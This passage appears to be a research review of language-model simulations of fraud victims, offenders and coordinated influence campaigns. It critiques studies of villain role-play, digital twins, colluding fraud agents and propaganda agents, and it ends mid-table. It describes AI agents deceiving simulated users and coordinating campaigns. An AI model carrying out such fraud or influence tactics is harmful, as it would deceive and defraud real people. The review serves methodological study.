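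One example shows a kind of failure that would matter in a simulation. Asked to play two scheming rulers from a fantasy novel, each trying to outwit the other, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. GLM-4.6, the best model at playing villains, wrote a tense exchange of hints and provocations for the same scene. The models' ranking at playing villains had little to do with their general ability. GLM-4.6 ranked tenth on a leaderboard of chat performance, while Claude Opus 4.1 tied for first there but ranked fourteenth at playing villains.

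A simulated fraudster who loses his temper will probably deceive fewer people than a real one. A filter for hostile language will also catch him more easily, so the simulation would overstate that filter's effectiveness relative to measures such as a delay on large payments.

A newer test supports the view that safety training is partly responsible. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five open models played 211 characters, 102 of them newly invented so that they could not have appeared in the training text. The models played famous and new characters about equally well, but every model played immoral characters worse than moral ones.

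Jun and colleagues then compared two versions of one model, OLMo 3.1, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people prefer. Training widened the score gap between moral and immoral characters from 4.5 to 7.6 points. The part of the score that measures faithfulness to the profile rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. The 4.5-point gap existed before this training, though, and Jun and colleagues suggest that immoral profiles may be harder to play because they involve more conflict and manipulation.

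The decline was steepest for motivations, especially goals and morality, and slight for personality traits such as extraversion. A simulated fraudster could therefore have a realistic personality but unrealistic goals. Jun and colleagues partly corrected this by running the model twice, once with the full profile and once with its immoral parts removed, and amplifying the difference between the two sets of word probabilities. In one small model, this raised the faithfulness score of immoral characters from 6.4 to 14.4. The result also makes it less likely that the judging model simply gives nice characters higher scores, because making the characters nastier raised theirs.

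### Obeying an instruction and portraying an offender

A modeller will notice if a model refuses to play a fraudster, but an inaccurate portrayal is harder to detect. Compliance shows only that the model writes the sort of text the prompt asks for. For the portrayal to be accurate, the simulated fraudster's choices about whom to approach, how long to build trust before mentioning money, and when to give up must also match those of real offenders, and occur about as often.

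An agent may be clumsier than a real offender, or it may do more damage than a bored employee working through a script, because it never tires, writes faultless messages and pursues every target. When an agent gets a simulated user to pay, the result therefore supports only the claim that such abuse is possible.

Fictional villains are only a rough proxy for real offenders. Novelists usually want readers to recognise a villain, whereas a successful romance fraudster may seem kind for months. A model could play a sadistic king badly and a fraudster well, or the reverse.

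Few studies compare simulated offenders with real ones. *CrimeMind* (2025) places language-model offenders in a simulated city, where they look for targets and weigh the risks according to routine activity theory, which holds that crime occurs when a motivated offender meets a suitable target and nobody is there to intervene. The study compares the simulated distribution of crime with the real one. This tests only the aggregate result, and as with the school model, wrong individual decisions could still produce an accurate crime map. Nobody seems to have published a comparison with the decisions of individual offenders. For fraud, this would be feasible wherever investigators have seized chat records. Researchers could give the model many real conversations, each cut off at some point, and check whether its next moves are distributed like the fraudsters' own.

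### Predicting the results of experiments

The most favourable evidence on targets is about average effects. For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (2026), Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would under each experimental condition. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and GPT-4 did about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, gives a correlation of 0.85 for a slightly different set of effects. Memory of published results can't explain all of this, because correlations stayed high for studies that were not public when the model's training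 data ended.

However, the predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to a commentary by Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlations were also lower in a second archive of 15 very large studies, although human experts did no better there. This suggests that a fraud simulation might help identify which of several warnings works best, but would be less reliable for estimating how many losses that warning would prevent. Even the evidence on ranking warnings mostly concerns what people say in surveys, and someone who says they would ignore a suspicious message may still pay.

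Simulations can also produce effects that were not found in people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulated participants reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81 per cent of the main effects. But up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations.

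Suppose a bank used a model with both of these rates to screen 200 warnings, half of which work. The simulation would show a significant effect for 81 of the useful warnings and 83 of the useless ones, so the bank would learn almost nothing from whether a warning passed. The two rates are the highest across several models, so a particular model may do better. The simulation would be more useful to a bank that knows some warning will help and wants the best one than to a bank that wants to know whether warnings help at all.

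### Digital twins of particular people

A digital twin is a language-model agent that uses detailed information about one real person to predict that person's answers. Park and colleagues built twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews. The twins predicted people's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

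Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got a much less impressive result. They made a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the twins and the people new questions. Their 19 studies covered 1,784 people and 164 outcomes, including willingness to share misinformation. Accuracy in the table is one minus the average error as a share of the answer scale, and the correlation measures how well the twins' answers distinguish one person from another.

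| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, language model without a persona | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75 per cent is only 12 points higher than the 63 per cent that random answers score. A correlation of 0.20 means that the twins account for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' mean was typically about as far from the human mean as the mean of a random sample of ten people would be.

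Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how results as different as 85 per cent and 0.20 can both be correct. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so a model that reproduces only the average answer to each question will look accurate on most measures. Ahn and colleagues subtracted that average and measured how well the model predicted the remaining differences between people on each question. In four public datasets, the predictions accounted for only 1.8 to 10.8 per cent of these differences. Predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model in all four.

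The twins' predictions captured only a small part of the stable variance in people's answers. Some of the variance is unpredictable because people are inconsistent, but 61 per cent was stable when one group answered the same questions again about four weeks later. More recent models did not help, and some, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored below GPT-4.1. A simple regression on the same personal records did about two to three times as well as the language model, though it had the advantage of learning from other people's answers to the question.

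The study closest to influence operations is *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, by Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026). They asked 1,511 Serbians to react to 56 real posts each and had 27 language models predict the reactions from descriptions of the participants. In the stricter of two tests, the agents had to predict whether a person would like or dislike a post. The agents scored 0.29 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. A conventional classifier based on weighted word counts scored 0.36.

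The comparison slightly favoured the classifier, because it had learned from human reactions and the agents had not. A modeller without any human data would have to use the agents, but one with a few thousand recorded reactions could get better predictions from a program that takes very little computing power, much like the classifier in Murić and colleagues' simulation. *Can you out-predict the AI?*, the study's companion web page, reports that the agents correctly predicted about 68 per cent of reactions to positively framed posts but only 55 per cent for negatively framed ones. This weakness matters because many fraudulent messages and much propaganda rely on fear or anger. The choice of model also affected accuracy by 13 percentage points, more than adding detail to the personas did, which suggests that a simulated loss rate could depend heavily on which model plays the victims.

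Peng and colleagues found other distortions that would affect simulated victims. The twins often gave perfect answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did. The extra knowledge would make them harder to defraud and the extra trust would make them easier to defraud, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The twins were also less accurate for people with low incomes, little education or strong political views, which is a problem if a campaign targets any of these groups.

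### The average persona

Even a simulated group with the right average can have too little variety. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) call this the "average persona" problem in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. In one experiment they discuss, GPT-4 and human players each chose a number. Both often chose 33, 50 or 66, but GPT-4 chose the numbers in between much less often than people did. In the digital twin studies, the twins' answers varied less than the people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

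How much this matters depends on where the harm falls. Suppose susceptibility to a certain fraud follows a bell curve, and only people more than two standard deviations above the average lose money. In a population of 100,000 there are 2,275 of them. Now simulate the same population with the correct average but a narrower spread. If k is the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one, the share of victims becomes

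P(Z > 2/k)

where Z is a standard normal variable. The table applies this to the median spread ratios that Ahn and colleagues measured in their four datasets.

| Source of the spread ratio | k | Victims per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Real population | 1 | 2,275 |
| US election survey | 0.99 | 2,168 |
| Peng and colleagues' digital twins | 0.63 | 75 |
| Earlier twins of the same group of people | 0.58 | 28 |
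| Collection of 210 social science experiments | 0.49 | 2 |

With the twins' spread, the simulation misses 97 per cent of the victims although its average is exactly right. (These ratios come from survey answers, and nobody has measured the ratio for susceptibility to fraud.)

A simulation can also misrank two frauds. For example, a cruder fraud might catch everyone more than one standard deviation above the average and take £100 from each victim, while the elaborate one takes £2,000. In the real population, the crude fraud costs £1.6 million per 100,000 people and the elaborate one £4.6 million. In a simulation with a spread ratio of 0.63, the figures are £560,000 and £150,000, so the crude fraud appears to be the greater threat. This happens because the narrow spread removes a much larger share of the victims at the extreme than of those nearer the middle.

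Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half had checked how much behaviour varied between agents. They don't conclude that every agent must be accurate, because the agents on Schelling's grid segregate even when they all follow the same rule, and some research questions concern only typical behaviour. They advise limiting claims to qualitative patterns in the group when agents vary too little. Such a simulation therefore couldn't be used to estimate losses from a fraud that depends on a vulnerable minority.

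Modellers could stretch the simulated answers around their average until the spread is right. In the bell-curve example, this would restore the number of victims but would not identify them. Suppose a bank wants to protect the most susceptible tenth of its customers and picks them by their digital twins' scores. If those scores correlate with real susceptibility at 0.20, and both follow bell curves, the bank will reach about 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent if it picked customers at random. In the earlier fraud model with a vulnerable tenth, most of the losses would remain after screening this weak.

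### Fine-tuning and correction with human data

One reply to these results is that the models were not trained for the task. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, fine-tuned several models on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies that were not in the training data, their best model's predictions were 36 per cent closer to the distribution of human answers.

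Ahn and colleagues tested a model from this project on 40 held-out studies, and its predictions were still less accurate than simply using the average human answer. They also compared two other models before and after fine-tuning on people's earlier answers. In the twin studies, fine-tuning raised the spread of the models' answers from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, which would correct most of the threshold problem. But the models became worse at predicting how a particular person's answer to a particular question would differ from other people's. Fine-tuning may therefore help to estimate how many people are vulnerable but make it harder to identify them.

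Another reply is to use richer personas, and the richest that anyone has tried on a large scale are based on interviews. Peng and colleagues object that the interview data are not public, so outsiders can't check how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. In their own data, Ahn and colleagues found that going from 14 demographic facts to hundreds of earlier answers raised the share of individual differences that GPT-4.1 could explain only from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent. *Seeing Is Not Perceiving* (2026), a study of simulated consumers, reports that adding background evidence to the prompt brought the average closer to the human one in all four set-ups tested, but the spread stayed much too narrow in every one. With GPT-5.4 mini, the spread ratio rose only from about 0.34 to 0.40 in one format and from 0.35 to 0.49 in another.

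Hullman and colleagues prefer to assume that the simulated answers are wrong and use a human sample to correct them. In a simple version of this method, researchers question a random sample of n people, simulate the same people, and also simulate a much larger number of others. The corrected estimate is

human average + λ × (average of all the other twins − average of the sample's twins)

where λ is a weight that the researchers choose. Suppose 8 per cent of the people in the sample say they would pay a fraudulent invoice, compared with 5 per cent of their twins and 4 per cent of the other twins. The sample seems to be slightly more gullible than the population, so with λ = 1 the estimate drops to 7 per cent. It doesn't matter that the twins are too cautious, since that error is in both of their averages and cancels out.

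Whether this is worth doing depends on how well the twins track individuals. With a very large number of twins, the variance of the estimate, compared with using the human sample alone, is

1 − 2λrk + λ²k²

where r is the correlation between people and their twins, and k is again the spread ratio. With r at 0.20, k at 0.63 and λ at 1, this comes to 1.14, so adding the twins makes the estimate less precise. The best weight is r/k, about 0.32, and it brings the variance down to 1 − r², or 0.96. In other words, 500 people plus an unlimited supply of twins are worth about 520 people. Better predictions would increase the benefit, and van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, provide software for choosing among estimators of this type and dividing a budget between people and simulations.

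Unlike the other methods, the correction does not depend on how well the agents imitate people. It requires a random sample from the right population and an outcome that researchers can measure in people. They can't defraud anyone to measure that outcome, so they have to use stated intentions or a harmless test message. The method corrects the average answer of agents who respond separately, but agents that pass when tested alone may still form an unrealistic population once they influence one another.

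## Simulated influence accounts that coordinate

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents running an influence campaign begin to work together. They concluded that such agents can reproduce the coordination of real campaigns without human guidance.

Ten campaign agents share a simulated network with 40 ordinary agents, whose profiles come from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of the ordinary agents lean towards the campaign's message and half oppose it. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, plays all 50. At each of 50 steps, an agent sees up to 100 posts, half from accounts it follows and half from random others, and can post, comment, re-share, follow or stay silent. The campaign agents have to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they know at the start. There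 are three conditions:

- **Shared goal:** each campaign agent knows the task but not who else is working on it.
- **Known teammates:** the prompt also names the other campaign agents.
- **Collective decisions:** every five steps, the campaign agents also review their results in private and propose three strategies each. A separate agent ranks the five most popular and sends them back to the group.

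A preprint by Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) reports three runs per condition, and the version published at the 2026 Web Conference reports ten. In the table, density is the share of possible links between campaign agents that they used by commenting or re-sharing. Text similarity measures how close their posts are in meaning, with a maximum of 1.

| Measure | Runs | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions |
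|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of re-shares that stay within the group | 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| | 10 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Network density | 3 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| | 10 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Text similarity | 3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| | 10 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Naming the teammates raised density and re-shares within the group about as much as regular strategy meetings did. But ten agents have only 90 possible links (each agent can respond to nine others), and a density of 0.90 means they used 81 of them, so the meetings could hardly have added much.

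Orlando and colleagues also simulated 500 agents, 100 of them campaigners, apparently with one run per condition. Density fell to 0.028 with a shared goal alone, 0.044 with known teammates and 0.048 with collective decisions, so the level depends heavily on the size of the simulation. The shared goal still produced the least coordination, but the order of the other two conditions reversed, with collective decisions now higher on density and known teammates higher on text similarity. The simulations therefore support the claim that agents coordinate more in either of these conditions than with a shared goal alone, but they don't support a ranking of the two.

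### Counting runs instead of posts

The published article marks the increases in text similarity as highly significant (p < 0.001), including the increase from 0.86 to 0.87. Orlando and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which assumes independent values, but they applied it to pairs of posts, and pairs that share a post aren't independent. If ten agents write 25 posts each, a run has 250 posts and 31,125 pairs, and changing one post alters 249 of those pairs. The posts themselves aren't independent because the agents read and imitate one another, so a phrase that catches on early can shape what the group writes afterwards.

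Suppose a condition has R runs with m posts each, and ρ is the correlation between posts from the same run. For estimating an average, the posts are worth only

R·m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent posts. With three runs, 250 posts per run and a ρ of 0.1, the 750 posts are worth about 29. Making each run ten times as long would raise this only to 30, while ten runs of the original length would raise it to 97.

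For re-shares within the group, density and hashtag use, Orlando and colleagues treated the run as the unit of analysis and chose not to test the differences because they had too few runs. This was right for the preprint. With three runs per condition, the two-sided p-value would be 0.1 even if every run in one condition scored higher than every run in the other. With ten runs per condition, the same result would have a p-value of about 0.00001, so a test would have been worthwhile.

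A rough check is to divide the difference between two conditions by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations between runs. A ratio above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Difference in standard errors | Published test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-shares within the group | 0.83 ± 0.08 | 0.96 ± 0.02 | 5.0 | none |
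| Network density | 0.75 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.06 | 6.1 | none |
| Re-sharing of the same posts | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 0.30 ± 0.04 | 1.9 | p < 0.001 |
| Text similarity | 0.86 ± 0.08 | 0.87 ± 0.08 | 0.3 | p < 0.001 |

The two differences without a published test are the convincing ones, and the difference in text similarity could easily be chance. (This takes the ± figures as standard deviations between runs, which is how the article appears to label them.)

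The hashtag results are weaker than they look. The share of original posts with the hashtag rose from 0.42 to 0.47 and 0.54 across the three conditions, but the standard deviation with a shared goal was 0.19, larger than the whole increase. The preprint and the published article report identical shares and standard deviations, although the preprint attributes them to three runs and the article to ten. Seven more runs would almost certainly have changed some of the decimals, so the published figures probably still come from the first three runs.

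More runs would take a long time. Each step took about an hour of computing, so 30 runs of 50 steps would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one machine. They would also only reduce the uncertainty about how Llama 3.3 behaves in this set-up. Orlando and colleagues tried three smaller models, which often struggled to write suitable campaign posts, and they list relying on a single model as one of the study's limitations.

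### Following orders

The prompt that Orlando and colleagues used for known teammates lists their names, but it also includes the order "You must actively coordinate your activities with the following users" and adds that coordination is "not optional". They nevertheless describe the coordination as emergent and write that the agents had no explicit coordination guidelines. Their finding that "simply revealing" the teammates is enough doesn't follow, because the agents received the names and the order together. Adding one condition with only the names and another with only the order would show which mattered.

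The strategy meetings have a similar problem. Orlando and colleagues report that the agents converged on five strategies that closely mirror real operations: amplifying successful posts, keeping messages consistent, engaging receptive audiences, promoting one another and using shared phrases. But the prompt for the meetings included an instruction to focus on "message consistency, audience engagement, and collaborative campaign strategies", and four of the five strategies largely restate it. The ODD protocol distinguishes between emergent results and results that the rules impose. By that standard, only the amplification of successful posts has much claim to be emergent.

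The shared-goal condition is a better test for emergence, since those agents were given no names and no order to coordinate. Still, 83 per cent of their re-shares went to other campaign agents, compared with 18 per cent if they had picked accounts at random. A simple explanation is that the agents had to spread a hashtag that only campaign agents were using at first. Ten unconnected fans of the candidate might produce the same figure, and simulating them would be an easy control.

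*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* shows how to run such controls. It randomly assigned groups of agents to three versions of the prompt for a guessing game without direct communication. The agents showed little coordinated alignment when the prompt had neither personas nor an instruction to think about what the others might do. Because the versions differed by specific additions, the experiment could link changes in behaviour to particular parts of the prompt.

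The University of Southern California's press release goes further than the article. In *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, calls automated campaigns "already technically possible" and expects them to be much harder to detect. The simulation supports only the claim that agents can keep posting and amplifying one another without further human help once someone has given them a goal and told them to coordinate. It provides no evidence on detection, because it has no moderation or account suspensions and the researchers did not test a detector. A group that directs 96 per cent of its re-shares at itself might be quite easy to spot. The article says that the results are comparative and don't estimate real-world impact.

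### Resembling a real campaign

Orlando and colleagues took their hypotheses from studies of real operations, which had found that coordinated accounts form dense clusters, repeat the same talking points and re-share the same posts. The simulated campaign agents did all of these things more than the ordinary agents. The direction of these differences matches the earlier findings, but the article contains no values from a real campaign that could show whether the simulated values are close to real ones.

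In the simulation, campaign agents were about 2.5 to 3.2 times as similar to one another in the posts they re-shared as ordinary agents were. Researchers could use the same program to calculate this ratio for a real campaign, comparing its accounts with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. They could also measure density and text similarity, so that the simulation would have to match several patterns at once.

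The modellers would have to choose a particular campaign, because real ones differ so much that almost any simulated campaign will resemble one of them in some respect. Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, studied the retweet networks of 19 state-backed campaigns. Campaign accounts made up 51 per cent of a Spanish network but less than 0.1 per cent of a Russian one, with a median of about 4 per cent. The simulation's share of 20 per cent is within this range but well above the median. The shares in the real networks also depend on how researchers collected the other accounts. Di Marco and colleagues also estimated how far content would spread from the campaign accounts. Some campaigns did as well as or better than an equal number of the network's most central accounts, while others had much less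 influence.

### Have the models read about it?

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about influence operations, so even agents that closely match real operators may do so because they are repeating published descriptions. The best-known version of this data-leakage objection concerns a simpler experiment on social conventions.

In that experiment, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each choose from a set of names, such as F and J. The agents gained 100 points if they chose the same name and lost 50 if they didn't. Although each agent saw only its own past rounds, whole populations settled on one name. The researchers interpreted this as a convention emerging spontaneously.

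Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, gave 14 language models the description of the game and asked whether it reminded them of anything. Most recognised a coordination game and knew that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. They argue that the outcome can't show whether agents formed a convention or reproduced what they had read about such games. They also object that the program itself discards an agent's other names after a match, which makes agreement more likely.

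Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that recognising the game doesn't explain the results. When questioned, all the models responded as if they were playing against one partner. If each pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. Small groups of committed agents could also overturn an established convention, and populations of one Llama model sometimes switched conventions without any such group. Neither should happen if the agents were following a memorised script. The agents also couldn't have learned from the literature which name would win.

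This is a good defence of the convention experiment, but much of it doesn't carry over to influence campaigns. The names in the game were interchangeable, whereas many books, articles and official reports describe the tactics of influence operations. Orlando and colleagues' agents didn't have to recognise the situation, because the prompt described them as state-sponsored operators in an "orchestrated influence campaign".

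Leakage doesn't undermine a claim that coordination is possible, since a real operator could use the same model with the same knowledge. Human operators have also read about earlier campaigns, and Barrie and Törnberg point out that economics students reach the textbook outcome of coordination games more often than other people. But leakage is a serious problem for anyone who treats a simulation's resemblance to real campaigns as validation. It also affects comparisons between conditions, because a model trained on reports that organised teams coordinate more than isolated supporters may simply reproduce that difference.

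Asking a model whether it recognises a scenario is a useful first check, but it doesn't prove that the model relies on that knowledge when it acts. Several experiments could provide better evidence:

| Change to the simulation | If agents repeat published descriptions | If agents respond to their situation |
|---|---|---|
| Give the same task without mentioning operators or campaigns | Coordination weakens | Coordination continues |
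| Hide posts from ordinary users once the group has re-shared them | Agents keep re-sharing one another | Agents notice the lost attention and change tactics |
| Use a model trained without texts about influence operations | Coordination weakens | Coordination continues |

The second experiment is probably the most informative, because the usual tactic fails in it. It would also be easy to run, since the agents already receive feedback on how their posts perform. Removing the incriminating words is less conclusive, because Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a scenario prevents a model from recognising its structure, and a change of wording can also alter behaviour for other reasons. The third experiment is expensive because it requires training a model from scratch.

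### Takedown archives and threat reports

Validation against real campaigns depends mostly on the data platforms have released. The largest source is Twitter's archive of the operations it removed. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) reports that the archive contains more than 141 datasets, with tweets from operators in 21 countries between 2008 and 2021.

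The archive contains only the operators, so researchers need ordinary accounts for comparison. For *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), Seckin, Pote and colleagues collected more than 13 million posts by 303,000 accounts that had used the same hashtags as 26 of the campaigns on the same dates. The comparison is imperfect because the data include full histories for the operators but at most 100 posts per day, on selected days, for ordinary accounts. The ordinary accounts may also include spammers who coordinate for other reasons. Updating the collection has become too expensive since Twitter closed its research access, and *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) still uses the same 26 campaigns.

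AI companies are another source. In *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026), OpenAI described two operations that had used ChatGPT. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026), the centre hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published seems to have been their own research rather than AI-generated text. The Iranian operation published nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

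Neither operation looks much like ten accounts re-sharing one another's posts. Orlando and colleagues' agents can't hire anyone, found an institute or offer an article to a newspaper, so their simulation could not have produced the main tactics of either operation. To represent these operations, a modeller would have to add editors and employees as agents, and data on how often real ones are deceived.

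Company reports can contain evidence that platform data lack. Huo (2026) explains in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their superiors, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. But each company sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform and that operators may use different AI models for different parts of their work.

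### The campaigns nobody caught

Both sources contain only campaigns that someone detected and chose to disclose. François and douek (2021), in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, warn that platform disclosures are incomplete and that nobody knows how many campaigns exist. Twitter's archive covered only operations that Twitter could reliably attribute to a state, while Facebook also disclosed domestic campaigns by private groups. A platform may also remove a campaign as ordinary spam, in which case its data never reach the archive.

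Detection can be incomplete even for a known operation. Twitter released data on 7,340 accounts that it linked to Turkey's ruling party, and *Information Operations in Turkey* (2021) identified another 7,973 suspected accounts that were still live. DiResta reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

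Missing campaigns bias the data because they tend to differ from the detected ones. Investigators often find campaigns by looking for accounts that behave alike, so tightly coordinated campaigns are more likely to end up in the data. For example, if half of all campaigns coordinated tightly and half loosely, and platforms detected 60 per cent of the tight ones but only 10 per cent of the loose ones, tight campaigns would make up 86 per cent of the data.

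A simulation calibrated to this archive will mostly produce tight campaigns. The platforms' detector will catch 53 per cent of these simulated campaigns, although it catches only 35 per cent of real ones. This is a particular danger for the proposal by Schroeder and colleagues to use simulated swarms to test and recalibrate detectors, because the simulated campaigns would mostly be the kind the detector already finds. More simulated data of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

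The effect on estimates of harm is harder to predict. Undetected campaigns may be small and unsuccessful, or they may last longer and reach more people because nobody stops them.

If modellers knew the detection rates, they could correct the calibration by giving each detected loose campaign six times the weight of a tight one. They can try to estimate the total number of campaigns from the overlap between two searches. If one search finds 60 campaigns, another finds 40 and 20 appear in both, the estimated total is 60 × 40 / 20 = 120. This assumes that the searches are independent, but François and douek describe how platforms follow up one another's discoveries and receive tips from governments, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Campaigns that are hard for everyone to find also make it too low.

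### Testing on operations exposed later

Orlando and colleagues plan to calibrate their agents with data from verified operations. The archived campaigns are suitable for calibration, despite the biases described above, but they are a poor choice for validation because they date from 2021 or earlier, and Llama 3.3's training data may include both the operators' posts and the research about them.

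Operations exposed after a model's training ended make a better test. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so its training data can't include OpenAI's October 2026 report or *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), which describes the promotion of the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community. A modeller could give the agents only the operators' goal and resources, turn off web search, fix the prompts and scoring rules in advance, and compare the simulated tactics with the reported ones. The modeller would also need to check when information about the operation first became public, because some of its posts or articles may have been online long before anyone exposed it.

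A match on familiar tactics, such as fake personas, would still be weak evidence, since the model learned them from earlier campaigns. The evidence would be stronger if the agents reproduced something that distinguished the new operation from older ones, such as its division of work between hired researchers and AI-generated material. Testing the amount of coordination would require data on individual posts and re-shares, which company reports rarely provide. Newly exposed operations are also only those that someone detected, so a simulation could match them and still be wrong about undetected ones.

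## Simulated financial fraud and the choice of victim model

A fraud simulation should be easier to check than a simulated influence campaign, because national surveys record every year how many people report being victims of fraud. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Agents Collude Online*, simulated financial fraud on a social network with a benchmark called MultiAgentFinancialFraudBench. In their headline result, ten cooperating fraudsters deceived 41 of 100 users. When a different language model played the fraudsters, the number of users deceived was 11, 4 or 1, depending on which model played the users.

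### Ten offenders and a hundred users

The benchmark covers 28 types of fraud, from fake lotteries to romance scams. The ten malicious agents start with posts that the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote in advance. The 100 benign agents each have an age, a gender and personality scores. All agents can publish posts, comment, follow others and send private messages, and the benign agents can also transfer money, click on a link or submit personal information. In a successful fraud, a post attracts a user, a private chat builds trust, and the offender then asks for money.

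Ren and colleagues report two success rates:

conversation rate = private chats that end in fraud / all private chats between offenders and users

population rate = users defrauded / all users

When DeepSeek-R1 played the offenders, the conversation rate was 60.2 per cent and the population rate was 41 per cent. The rates fell to 35 and 17 per cent when the offenders could no longer coordinate in private.

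Ren and colleagues conclude on a summary slide that agents "can spontaneously collude". But in the prompt, the designers tell every malicious agent that it belongs to a group with a shared goal, and show it what its partners have learned so far. By the standard of the ODD protocol, they imposed the collusion. The experiment does test whether a private channel makes such a group more harmful.

The population rate combines reach and persuasion, and the article's figures allow a rough separation of the two. DeepSeek-R1's agents contacted about 75 of the 100 users in private, and DeepSeek-V3's only 16. If these counts come from the same runs as the success rates, and every victim had a private chat first, then

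DeepSeek-R1: 0.75 × 0.55 ≈ 0.41

DeepSeek-V3: 0.16 × 0.69 ≈ 0.11

where the second number is the share of contacted users who became victims. DeepSeek-R1 did more harm by reaching more people, even though it succeeded with a smaller share of them.

Ren and colleagues also suggest that long conversations may erode victims' ability to recognise fraud. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 10.8 per cent of chats limited to 5 rounds and 60.2 per cent of those limited to 40. But even with no loss of vigilance, a constant risk of 2.26 per cent per round would raise the success rate almost as much, from 10.8 to 59.9 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate rose more, from 10.2 to 76.5 per cent, so declining vigilance may help explain the increase for that model.

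### Changing the victims

In most of the experiments, Qwen-2.5-32B played the users. Ren and colleagues also kept DeepSeek-V3 as the offender and changed the victim model.

| Victim model | Population rate | Conversation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 11% | 45.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 4% | 9.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% | 0.0% |

(The last row has a victim but no successful chat, so either some fraud happened outside the chats or the two rates count different things.)

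Ren and colleagues conclude that stronger models resist fraud better. This is plausible, but they tested only three models, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, also wrote the original posts and played the offenders, so it may have recognised its own style. The results are hard to use for a risk estimate because the study didn't compare any of the three models with people. A modeller could get a low figure by choosing DeepSeek-V3 or a high one by choosing the smaller Qwen model, and no evidence in the article would favour either choice. Earlier comparisons of language-model agents with people don't settle which is more realistic, since the agents were both better informed and more trusting than people.

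The prompt could also affect the rates. It lists transferring money alongside liking and commenting as things a Twitter user can do. Real users have to leave the conversation and open a banking app, which gives them time to think. Ren and colleagues didn't test how much the rates depend on this wording.

They also tried only one offender model against more than one victim model. Their ranking of offender models might therefore change with different victims.

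### The number of offenders per user

In the standard set-up, one account in eleven belongs to a fraudster. Ren and colleagues varied this by adding users while keeping ten offenders.

| Users | Population rate | Victims | Victims per offender |
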